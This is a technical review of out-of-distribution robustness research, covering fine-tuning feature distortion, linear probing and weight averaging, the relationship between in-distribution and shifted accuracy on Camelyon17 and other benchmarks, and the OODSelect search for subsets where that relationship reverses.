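They did not report ID accuracies for these backbones, so the gains from size could lie on the ID-OOD trend line or above it. The results support choosing a larger backbone for PACS, but don't show how OOD accuracy relates to ID accuracy.

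### How fine-tuning distorts features

OpenCLIP scored 98.5% zero-shot on the high-alignment images of PACS, but only 87.1% after fine-tuning with ERM. Training on seven classes in three styles made the network worse at recognising those classes in a fourth style. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for losses of this kind.

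"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the final classifier, or head. Its theory uses a network with two linear layers, where the first layer B produces the features and the head v combines them into a prediction. With squared loss, each gradient step changes B only in directions that occur in the training inputs, so the features of an input perpendicular to all of them do not change. The same head applies to every input, so fitting it to the changed features makes it wrong for the unchanged ones.

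For example, suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pre-training has produced the ideal feature x₁ + x₂. The head multiplies this feature by a number v, which should be 2. x₂ is zero in all the training data but can take any value in OOD data.

- Linear probing keeps the feature and learns v = 2. The prediction is correct everywhere.
- Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and the feature's weight on x₁ together. With very small steps, they end at about 1.25 and 1.60, whose product is 2, so the training data fit perfectly. The weight on x₂ is still 1, so the network predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

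For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the fine-tuned network outputs 1.25 instead of the correct 2. Early stopping doesn't help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect features and a randomly initialised head, fine-tuning has a positive OOD error throughout training, while linear probing has none. The proof requires OOD data that vary in directions missing from the training data.

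If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has an advantage on ID data because it can adjust them. This suggests linear probing first and then fine-tuning, a procedure called LP-FT. In the example, linear probing sets v to 2. Fine-tuning then starts with no training error, so it changes nothing and the prediction stays correct everywhere.

### Ten shifts, two ways of training

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on six training sets and ten OOD test sets, with backbones pre-trained by CLIP and other methods. They chose all settings using ID validation accuracy.

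| Average accuracy | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, 6 datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| OOD, 10 datasets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

On average, fine-tuning raised in-distribution (ID) accuracy by 2.2 points over linear probing and lowered out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by 6.9. DomainNet accounts for about a third of the OOD drop, but it is not an example of a trade-off, since fine-tuning on its sketches lowered ID accuracy too. The small training set may be the reason. Without DomainNet, the average OOD drop is about five points.

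On seven of the ten OOD tests, fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy, which counts against the idea that whatever improves ID accuracy also improves OOD accuracy. The three exceptions were DomainNet and two rebuilt test sets that closely resemble the training data, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2.

| Training data | OOD test | ID, probing | ID, fine-tuning | OOD, probing | OOD, fine-tuning |
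|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 91.8% | 97.3% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 91.8% | 97.3% | 85.1% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 79.7% | 81.7% | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 79.7% | 81.7% | 70.6% | 52.4% |
| FMoW, North America | FMoW, Africa and Europe | 49.1% | 56.5% | 36.6% | 32.0% |

In the CIFAR-10 rows, the same change in training raised accuracy by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10.1 and lowered it by 2.7 points on STL-10, so a developer who tested only on CIFAR-10.1 would have wrongly expected accuracy on STL-10 to rise too.

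Early stopping didn't close the gap in practice either. Even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD test accuracy to choose the stopping point and step size, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%. This fits the theory well, but direct measurements of the features give weaker support. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the simple theory some OOD features don't move at all. LP-FT moved both about a twentieth as far.

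The result also depends on the backbone. Fine-tuning could beat linear probing on OOD data when the pre-training method was older and weaker, which is consistent with the theory for poor features.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

A network can lose effective robustness while its OOD accuracy is still rising. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tested networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Some were pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

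Partway through fine-tuning, the pre-trained networks lay clearly above the line for ImageNet-V2. Their ID and OOD accuracies both continued to rise, but OOD accuracy rose by less than the line predicts, and by the end they had no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2. They kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random parameters never gained a significant amount of effective robustness.

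This may explain why Miller and colleagues found fine-tuned networks back on the line for CIFAR-10.2. It is also a milder problem than the one Kumar and colleagues describe. Stopping at the peak of effective robustness would have given lower accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. A developer who expects a shift like ImageNet-V2 should therefore continue training.

The peak was higher for larger models and for larger, more diverse pre-training datasets. When networks were pre-trained on random fractions of JFT, the peak rose with the fraction until it reached a plateau. In earlier work, reducing the size of ImageNet itself had made no difference, so more data seems to help only when it comes from a different distribution.

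Andreassen and colleagues also tested Mania and Sra's guess that CLIP classifies different images correctly than other models do. Zero-shot CLIP was right about an unusually large number of images that more accurate models got wrong, and so was the best JFT network at its peak. That network also correctly classified 237 of the images that every standard model in the comparison got wrong, or about 10% of them. Once it was fully fine-tuned, its predictions resembled those of the standard models.

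Preventing a network from forgetting its pre-training data did not help it retain effective robustness, although forgetting seemed an obvious cause of the loss. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet, its pre-training task. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness. Neither keeping the original ImageNet classes as outputs nor changing the order of easy and hard examples helped.

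### Averaging the old and new weights

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), combines the network before and after fine-tuning. It starts from a zero-shot model with parameters θ₀ and fine-tunes it in the usual way to get θ₁. The final network uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. If a parameter was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it, α = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the originals.

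Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high when a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning are averaged in any proportion. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a network with poor accuracy. When fine-tuning changes only a linear classifier, averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the two models' outputs.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) summarises the result of weight ensembling as higher OOD accuracy with no loss of ID accuracy. This contradicts the view that OOD accuracy depends on ID accuracy and nothing else, and it gives developers a way to improve OOD accuracy with little extra compute. Weight ensembling needs a zero-shot model that already performs the task reasonably well, so it suits CLIP better than a backbone with a new, randomly initialised head.

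### Tests on newer backbones and methods

Teterwak and colleagues' comparison includes several of these remedies on OpenCLIP. The next table gives OOD accuracy before the alignment split.

| Method | PACS | TerraIncognita | Average, 5 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 97.0% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 85.2% | 39.0% | 65.5% |
| LP-FT | 88.4% | 38.5% | 66.3% |
| MPA (weight averaging during training) | 94.3% | 50.7% | 73.6% |
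| CLIPood | 96.8% | 58.5% | 78.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on PACS, where the pre-trained features were already excellent, and improved it on camera traps, where those features were poor, as Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts. But their remedy, LP-FT, gained only 0.8 points over ERM on average, compared with 9.6 points in their own experiments. Weight averaging during training gained 8.1 points. CLIPood did best, but it also changes the loss, so averaging with the pre-trained weights may account for only part of its gain.

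Frozen features remain competitive in other recent work. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, CLIP B/16 with a linear classifier reached 96.7% on PACS, while fully fine-tuned OpenCLIP B/16 reached 85.2%. The comparison is rough because the two backbones had different pre-training data. Lyou and colleagues also found that a linear probe on CLIP beat MIRO.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Among seven fine-tuning strategies, averaged over six training domains, linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. The other five did about as well as full fine-tuning. The pre-trained features may have been too poor for linear probing to work well on training domains such as infographics and quick drawings. If so, the result is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' theory, but it still shows that freezing the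 backbone is not always safer.

The distortion that Cho and Chunara found between random augmentations may also make training unstable. In *PEER pressure*, Cho, Hwang and Lee (2025) study training on images from a single domain, varied by augmentation. They attribute fluctuations in accuracy on new domains during training to such distortion, and these fluctuations make it hard to decide when to stop. Averaging the weights from several points in training greatly reduced the fluctuations but raised accuracy only a little. Their full method, which also keeps the features close to those of the averaged network, improved accuracy as well.

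Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness in tasks other than classification. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) studies networks that reconstruct medical images from shortened scans. Fine-tuning a network trained on diverse scans improved its performance on the new dataset but worsened it on all the others. A hospital that fine-tunes such a network on its own scans may therefore need to test it again after changing scanners, even if accuracy on the current scanner has improved.

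## Tissue slides from a new hospital

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a change of hospital produced one of the main exceptions to the straight line that Miller and colleagues found. They used Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of small square images cut from lymph node slides. A network must decide whether the centre of each image contains tumour. The training set has 302,436 images from 30 slides at three hospitals. The ID test set has 33,560 other images from the same slides, and the OOD test set has 85,054 images from ten slides at another hospital. Half of the images in each set show tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Of the five hospitals in the full collection, three share a scanner type and the other two each use a different one, according to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026).

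Miller and colleagues found that tumour detectors with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. ID accuracy alone therefore could not be used to predict which of these models would work well on slides from a new hospital.

The drop also depends on the hospital. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 from random parameters. Its accuracy was 96.6% in-distribution, but 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at the other.

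### Looking for the source of the scatter

Miller and colleagues tried several changes to see which would tighten the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. The table gives R² for the fit of OOD to ID accuracy, for single training runs and for averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From random parameters, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
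| Same, stopped at the best ID validation accuracy | – | 0.77 |
| Same, stopped at the best accuracy on a further hospital | – | 0.46 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With colour changes that imitate other hospitals | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over seeds barely changed the first figure, so random variation between runs is not the main cause. ImageNet pre-training weakened the relationship. Colour augmentation raised OOD accuracy and removed much of the scatter, although single runs still varied a lot. It also gave every model a fairly high ID accuracy, so the tight fit might not extend to weaker models.

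Stopping early also helped, which suggests that the last part of training changes OOD accuracy in ways that ID accuracy doesn't reflect. Miller and colleagues didn't identify the mechanism.

The test sets may be part of the problem. Images from one slide resemble each other, so 85,054 images from ten slides carry much less information than the same number of unrelated images. To study this, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR-10 test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly distorting a smaller set of originals. The linear fit was very poor with one or two originals per class and much better with 100 or more. Repetition in the training set mattered far less, and R² was 0.89 even with two originals per class.

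The ID test images also come from the same slides as the training images, so a high ID score may partly reflect the model having learned features of those particular slides. The near-identical photographs in the early version of iWildCam raised a similar problem. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) split Camelyon17 images in a similar way and treated the ID scores as an upper bound because of this overlap in slides.

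### Underspecification

Even with perfect test sets, ID accuracy could be a poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital because of underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues examined in 2020. Suppose that tumours at the three training hospitals differ from healthy tissue in both the shape of their cells and their shade when stained. A network can reach 95% accuracy using either clue or a mixture, and the training loss differs little between these options. The network's random starting parameters may then determine which clue it uses. A network that relies on shade would fail at a hospital with a different stain, even though one that relies on shape would still work.

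Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) write in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that D'Amour and colleagues showed changing only the random seed can produce a variety of accuracies on Camelyon17.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) gives direct evidence that networks pick up hospital-specific appearance. It examined ten backbones pre-trained on tissue images and found that the features of all ten strongly reflected the hospital. When classifiers built on these features mistook one cancer type for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the wrong type from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 such backbones, where those with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69). Standardising the stain and also correcting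 the features did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

Underspecification explains why models with the same ID accuracy vary in OOD accuracy. It does not predict the pattern Teney and colleagues reported, in which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

### A falling trend within each network

They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. They froze each backbone and retrained only the final linear classifier, with ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the data). This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordinary ERM classifiers.

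To cover a wider range of solutions, they also trained groups of 24 classifiers on the same frozen features, with the loss

L = L_classification + λ L_diversity.

The diversity term takes the gradient of each classifier's highest class score with respect to the features, then sums the dot products of these gradients over every pair of classifiers. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the list of weights for the predicted class, so when the diversity term is low, different classifiers put their weight on different features. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because it produced a wide range of ID accuracies.

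Among the ERM classifiers built on one network, the seed of the final layer made little difference. The number of epochs mattered more, and for nearly all ten networks, classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The diversified classifiers extended this pattern over a much wider range and also included a range where both accuracies rose together. OOD accuracy thus seems to peak, after which a better fit to the training hospitals makes the classifier worse at a new one, contrary to the direction reading. For some networks the pattern was hard to see.

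### How a falling trend can look vertical

Wenzel and colleagues found no falling trend in any of their 172 dataset pairs, and their plot for Camelyon17 was vertical. Teney and colleagues argue that the choice of models can hide a trade-off. When they kept only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks in one plot, they also got a vertical line.

An invented example with two networks shows how this happens:

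| Network | Epochs | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 96% | 72% |
| A | 10 | 97% | 70% |
| B | 1 | 96% | 82% |
| B | 10 | 97% | 80% |

Within each network, OOD accuracy falls by two points for each point that ID accuracy rises. A plot of only the ten-epoch rows would show a vertical line, because both networks have 97% ID accuracy but their OOD accuracies differ by ten points. Even in a plot of all four rows, the difference between the networks would make the downward trend hard to notice.

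Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues point to the Spawrious benchmark, whose developers tuned every method for ID accuracy and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All the methods had ID accuracies of 98–99%, so the developers could hardly have found one. The same objection applies to any comparison that selects models by ID accuracy and then treats the results as evidence that doing so is harmless.

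However, the reconstruction doesn't prove that Wenzel and colleagues missed a trade-off. They varied training length and several other settings, so their experiment was broader than a plot of classifiers at one fixed epoch. Camelyon17 is also only one of their 172 pairs, and Teney and colleagues did not re-examine the others.

The falling trend among ordinary classifiers is also small. In close-up plots for a second held-out hospital, the ERM classifiers from one network spanned only about two points on each axis, while typical OOD accuracy ranged from about 80% for the weakest network to 88% for the strongest. A developer would therefore gain more from finding a better network than from stopping training at a better epoch.

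The large trade-offs come from the diversified classifiers, some of which have ID accuracies far below what a developer would normally accept. Still, these classifiers show that the same frozen features can support a classifier with lower ID and higher OOD accuracy. But diversification also produces classifiers that are worse on both tests, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably identify those with higher OOD accuracy without OOD data. They also diversified only the final layer, so they don't know what effect diversifying whole networks would have.

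Reviewers objected that earlier papers had never claimed the positive correlation was universal. In the supplement to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues agree that the earlier experiments did not show it was universal, but reply that the advice drawn from them goes further. Wenzel and colleagues, for instance, had told practitioners who want robustness to focus mainly on ID error. One real counterexample shows that this advice can fail, but gives little evidence of how often, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate.

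### Five other datasets

They then trained models on five more datasets without the diversity loss, using standard methods such as ERM, MixUp and class balancing. They repeated each run with ten seeds and measured accuracy both in-distribution and under domain shift after every epoch.

| Task | What shifts | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a research paper, from its abstract | time period | clearly falling |
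| Type of bird (Waterbirds) | background | clearly falling |
| Toxicity of comments (CivilComments) | demographic group mentioned | falling after fine-tuning, almost no trade-off with a linear probe |
| Male or female, from school portraits | time period | mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Readmission to hospital, from medical records | time period | mostly rising |

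Four of the five therefore showed some trade-off. The trade-off is least surprising in Waterbirds, because its designers pasted birds onto backgrounds so that the background predicts the type of bird in training but not in the test. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD score is also the accuracy on the worst-performing group. Methods that rebalance the groups are meant to raise this score, but they sometimes lower average accuracy.

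The research abstracts are stronger evidence because their shift is a natural change over time. The trade-off appeared across the epochs of a single run as well as across methods. If a developer had stopped training at the best ID accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on papers from the other period would already have peaked and fallen.

### A linear model of the trade-off

Teney and colleagues call the cause misspecification: the training objective rewards something that hurts on the new data. A model with two features is enough to show when this happens. Let y be the number to predict, and suppose that

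y = x₁ + ε and x₂ = y + η.

The feature x₁ is invariant because its relationship to y is the same everywhere. The error ε has mean 0 and variance a. The feature x₂ is spurious. Its error η also has mean 0, but the variance of η, b, is small in the ID data and larger in the OOD data. The errors are independent of each other and of x₁.

Let the prediction be (1 − w)x₁ + wx₂, where w is the weight on the spurious feature. The best linear predictor in each domain has this form, so requiring the weights to add up to 1 doesn't rule it out.

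1. The prediction error is (1 − w)(y − x₁) + w(y − x₂), which equals (1 − w)ε − wη.
2. Since ε and η are independent, the average squared error, or risk, is R(w) = (1 − w)²a + w²b.
3. This risk falls as w rises to a/(a + b), and increases after that.

More weight on the spurious feature therefore lowers ID risk and raises OOD risk exactly when

a/(a + b_OOD) < w < a/(a + b_ID).

For example, if a = 1, b_ID = 0.25 and b_OOD = 4, the trade-off lasts from w = 0.2 to w = 0.8.

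| Weight on the spurious feature | ID risk | OOD risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

If w grows gradually during training, both risks fall at first, then OOD risk rises while ID risk keeps falling. The diversified classifiers showed the same sequence on Camelyon17. With plenty of ID data, ERM ends near w = 0.8, where OOD risk is 2.6 times what it would be if the model ignored x₂.

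A mild shift does less damage. Substituting the ERM weight into the OOD risk shows that using x₂ is worse than ignoring it only if b_OOD > a + 2b_ID, which is 1.5 in this example. With b_OOD = 1, x₂ still helps on the new data, though ERM gives it too much weight. If the relationship reverses, so that x₂ = −y + η in the OOD data, any positive weight on x₂ raises OOD risk.

The trade-off also disappears when a = 0, because x₁ then predicts y perfectly and the best weight on x₂ is zero in both domains. Spurious features reduce ID loss only when the invariant features leave some error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, in regression with many features, learning the spurious ones can reduce ID loss but not OOD loss when they become independent of the useful ones.

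### Noisy labels and nuisance features

Wrong labels cause errors that no invariant feature can remove. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that these labels can make accuracy under domain shift fall as in-distribution accuracy rises.

On Colored MNIST, networks were trained until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test data had no wrong labels and a weaker link between colour and label. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

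They repeated the test on satellite images with more than 400 networks, using a version of the data in which the region is associated with the label. They added label noise with probability 0.5, far more than most real datasets contain.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relationship between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without added noise | complete | rising |
| Noisy | complete | falling |
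| Noisy | incomplete | rising, but weaker than without noise |

The networks in the last row stopped training early, were narrower or had stronger regularisation. In these two datasets, the trend reversed only when the data had both the spurious association and noisy labels, and the network fit the noisy labels completely.

Sanyal and colleagues explain this with nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the true label. Useful features cannot account for a wrong label, so a network that fits it must put weight on nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on ID data, but if the nuisance features shift in the new domain, the weights can add up to a large change in the classifier's score.

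They prove a version of this for a linear classifier that predicts the positive class when its score is above zero. Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features with weights of size between τ and M, and no ID input scores more than C. The shift changes only the nuisance features, each independently with a spread of at most σ. On average it pushes against the classifier with strength γ, measured per unit of nuisance weight. If C is at most τγk, a shift flips any given positive prediction with probability at least

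1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

For τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the guaranteed probability is 34% with 30 nuisance features, 89% with 50, and more than 99.9% with 100.

More data can make this worse, because at a fixed noise rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets raised ID accuracy whether or not the labels were noisy. They also raised OOD accuracy when the labels were clean, but lowered it when 20% were wrong. On CIFAR-10, however, Miller and colleagues found that more training data raised ID and OOD accuracy together, along the same line.

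The main difference between the two results is the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues' theorem assumes a random direction, which is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights when there are many dimensions. Sanyal and colleagues' result requires a shift that points at least partly against those weights. They argue that a shift is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular and that a slight component against the weights is enough. In their simulation, though, the falling trend was strongest when the shift pointed directly against the weights, and it gradually became a rising trend as the angle approached 90 degrees. A spurious association produces a shift against the weights, because the classifier learns to rely on a feature whose link to the label weakens or reverses in the new data. Label noise is therefore a plausible cause of falling trends where spurious associations exist,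 but Sanyal and colleagues did not test whether it explains the falling trend on Camelyon17.

### Later tests

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) measured the trade-off in text classification by comparing ERM with invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features that support the same classifier in every training domain. The experiments covered three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut, and reversed the shortcut in the OOD test. In all nine combinations, the invariant method had lower ID accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and higher OOD accuracy, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. These are large gains for a modest loss of ID accuracy, but they come from shifts designed to make the shortcut fail.

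Such shifts seem to be uncommon in standard benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features. It's also possible that harmful shifts of this kind are rare in practice, and an audit of existing benchmarks can't determine which reading is right. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a rising average can also hide a falling trend within part of a test set.

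On Camelyon17 itself, newer backbones lose less accuracy at the new hospital, so there is less room for a trade-off. Gao and colleagues' large CLIP model, for example, lost only about two points. Koyun trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of eight backbones, seven of them built for pathology, and tested transfer between all 20 ordered pairs of the five hospitals. More labelled images from the training hospital generally improved calibration at the new one. This is some evidence that fitting the training hospital better need not harm performance at other hospitals, though calibration can improve without accuracy improving.

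## Test sets whose average hides a reversal

OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy on a whole test set but fall on some of its images. Suppose three wildlife classifiers have ID accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%, and are tested on 80 ordinary photographs and 20 infrared ones from a new camera.

| ID accuracy | Ordinary images right, of 80 | Infrared images right, of 20 | OOD accuracy, all images | OOD accuracy, infrared |
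|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 12 | 52% | 60% |
| 85% | 48 | 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 90% | 56 | 8 | 64% | 40% |

A developer who picks the third model gets the best average accuracy at the new camera and the worst accuracy on infrared images. Each extra point of ID accuracy comes with two more points on ordinary images and two fewer on infrared ones. Because 80% of the test images are ordinary and 20% are infrared, average accuracy rises by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points. It would still rise with ID accuracy as long as infrared images made up less than half of the test set.

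The reversal is easy to see here because the images are already sorted into two groups. Most benchmarks have no group labels, so in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues search for the groups with a method called OODSelect.

### How OODSelect works

OODSelect looks for a subset of S test images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse:

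1. Train many models on the ID data. Record each model's ID accuracy and which OOD images it classifies correctly. Let Zᵢⱼ be 1 if model i gets image j right and 0 if it does not.
2. Give each image j a switch sⱼ, which is 1 if the image is in the subset and 0 otherwise. Model i's accuracy on the subset is then Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ.
3. Convert the ID and subset accuracies to the probit scale, and compute the correlation r(s) between them across all the models. It is 1 if the models lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one.
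4. Find the switches that make r(s) as low as possible while selecting exactly S images.

Nobody could try every way of choosing 1,000 images from 6,000. Adding the best image one at a time isn't reliable either, because an image's effect on the correlation depends on which images are already in the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues instead let each switch take any value between 0 and 1, and minimise

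r(s) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The second term penalises subsets of the wrong size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A small change in a switch now causes a small change in the objective, so the Adam optimiser can adjust the switches by following the gradient, as it would adjust a network's weights. The classifiers stay fixed.

This search can get stuck on a poor subset. For one Camelyon17 hospital, it found a correlation of −0.91 with 1,000 images and −0.99 with 5,000, but +0.07 with 2,500. A random half of the 5,000 images would probably have given a far more negative correlation than that. So a reversal may exist even if OODSelect doesn't find one.

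### How large the reversed subsets are

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The models covered more than 35 architectures, with and without pre-training. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings, and the remaining 20% to compute the reported correlations.

For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they list with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, their threshold for a reversal. It also gives the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

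| OOD test set | Correlation, all data | Size of subset | Share of test set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
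| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| TerraIncognita, one location | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The reversed subset makes up a larger share of the test set for the chest X-rays than for any other dataset. The task is to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and models train on four collections and are tested OOD on a fifth. The paper's plot shows a correlation of −0.60, instead of −0.46, for the 55,000 selected images and 0.86 for all 71,433. The evidence for a reversal is clearer in smaller subsets. With 30,000 images, both the ordinary and the rank correlation are −0.99. The ordinary correlation rises to −0.83 with 50,000 images, about zero with 60,000 and 0.85 with 70,000.

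At the wildlife location, a subset of 1,000 images has a correlation of −0.77, compared with 0.89 for all the images. Its rank correlation is only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18, so a few extreme models may account for much of the negative correlation. The subset of 1,500 images is better evidence because both correlations are clearly negative.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their results, and illustrate this with the X-rays, where the two measures agree. That conclusion doesn't hold for PACS or hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive, so models with higher ID accuracy still tended to do better on the selected images. The PACS correlation of −0.30 also has a standard error of 0.17, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a selection this small may not be informative.

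### Would any search find a reversal?

One objection is that anyone who searches for negative correlations will find them, because they could simply collect images that the stronger of two models gets wrong and the weaker one gets right. Mania and Sra found such images even when comparing ordinary ImageNet models.

Every correlation in the table comes from models that the search never used, and the reversal still appears. If the errors were mostly luck, it should have disappeared, since new models would make different chance errors. But a held-out ResNet-50 may make the same mistakes as a ResNet-152 used in the search, so Salaudeen and colleagues also held out whole model families, for example by searching with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions, though the example they show is again the X-rays, where the effect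 is strongest.

They also compared OODSelect with three other ways of choosing images:

- **Random subsets** kept the strong positive correlation, at 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays and 0.89 for 1,000 wildlife photographs. Size alone therefore doesn't cause the reversal.
- **The images that most models got wrong** usually gave correlations near zero or above it. For 25,000 comments the correlation was 0.98, against −0.96 with OODSelect.
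- **The images least like the training data**, according to CLIP features, often gave positive correlations and never reproduced the reversals. An unusual appearance is evidently not enough.

The comparison with hard images is less decisive for small subsets, because if every model gets every image wrong, their accuracies don't vary, and a correlation of zero can't show what caused the errors. In some larger subsets, difficulty alone did produce a reversal. The 2,500 hardest images from hospital 5 had a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with +0.26 for the 2,500 that OODSelect chose.

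Guessing could explain some reversals on hard images. In a task with two classes, a poorly trained model that guesses gets about half the images right, even where better models are nearly always wrong. Guessing can't explain the reversals on the Camelyon17 subsets, because all the models stayed above chance there, but some models were near or below chance at the wildlife location.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. If a healthy lung is labeled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to classify it as healthy and be marked wrong. The five X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines, so a model that has learned the guidelines behind its training labels well may score worse on test labels that follow different ones.

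Results from vision-language models, which classify images zero-shot, are evidence against wrong labels as the main cause of the reversal. If the labels were wrong, better vision-language models should also disagree with them, but these models' accuracy on the selected images rose with their ID accuracy. The correlation was 0.94 for X-rays, 0.84 for wildlife and 0.62 for VLCS, the lowest. The models weren't explicitly trained on the ID data, so they had less opportunity to learn its shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this doesn't make them robust, because both sets of images may be new to them, or both may have been in their pre-training data.

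Holding out models also doesn't test whether the reversal would recur on new images, since the search and the final test use the same images. Running the search on held-out ID images would be another useful check. If it found equally large reversed subsets there, domain shift would not be needed to explain the ones in the shifted test set.

### A large subset can contain a small reversal

The share of the test set in a reversed subset can also overstate the problem. The correlation measures how consistently accuracy on the subset falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, but not how far it falls. Images that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, make the subset larger without changing how the models rank.

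In the opening example, suppose that each model correctly labels every ordinary image that the weaker models label correctly. Then 40 of the ordinary images are labeled correctly by all three models, and 24 by none. Adding these 64 images to the 20 infrared ones gives a subset of 84, on which the models get 52, 50 and 48 right. This subset covers 84% of the test set, and accuracy on it still has a correlation of almost exactly −1 with ID accuracy. But the best and worst models differ by less than five points on it, compared with 20 points on the infrared images.

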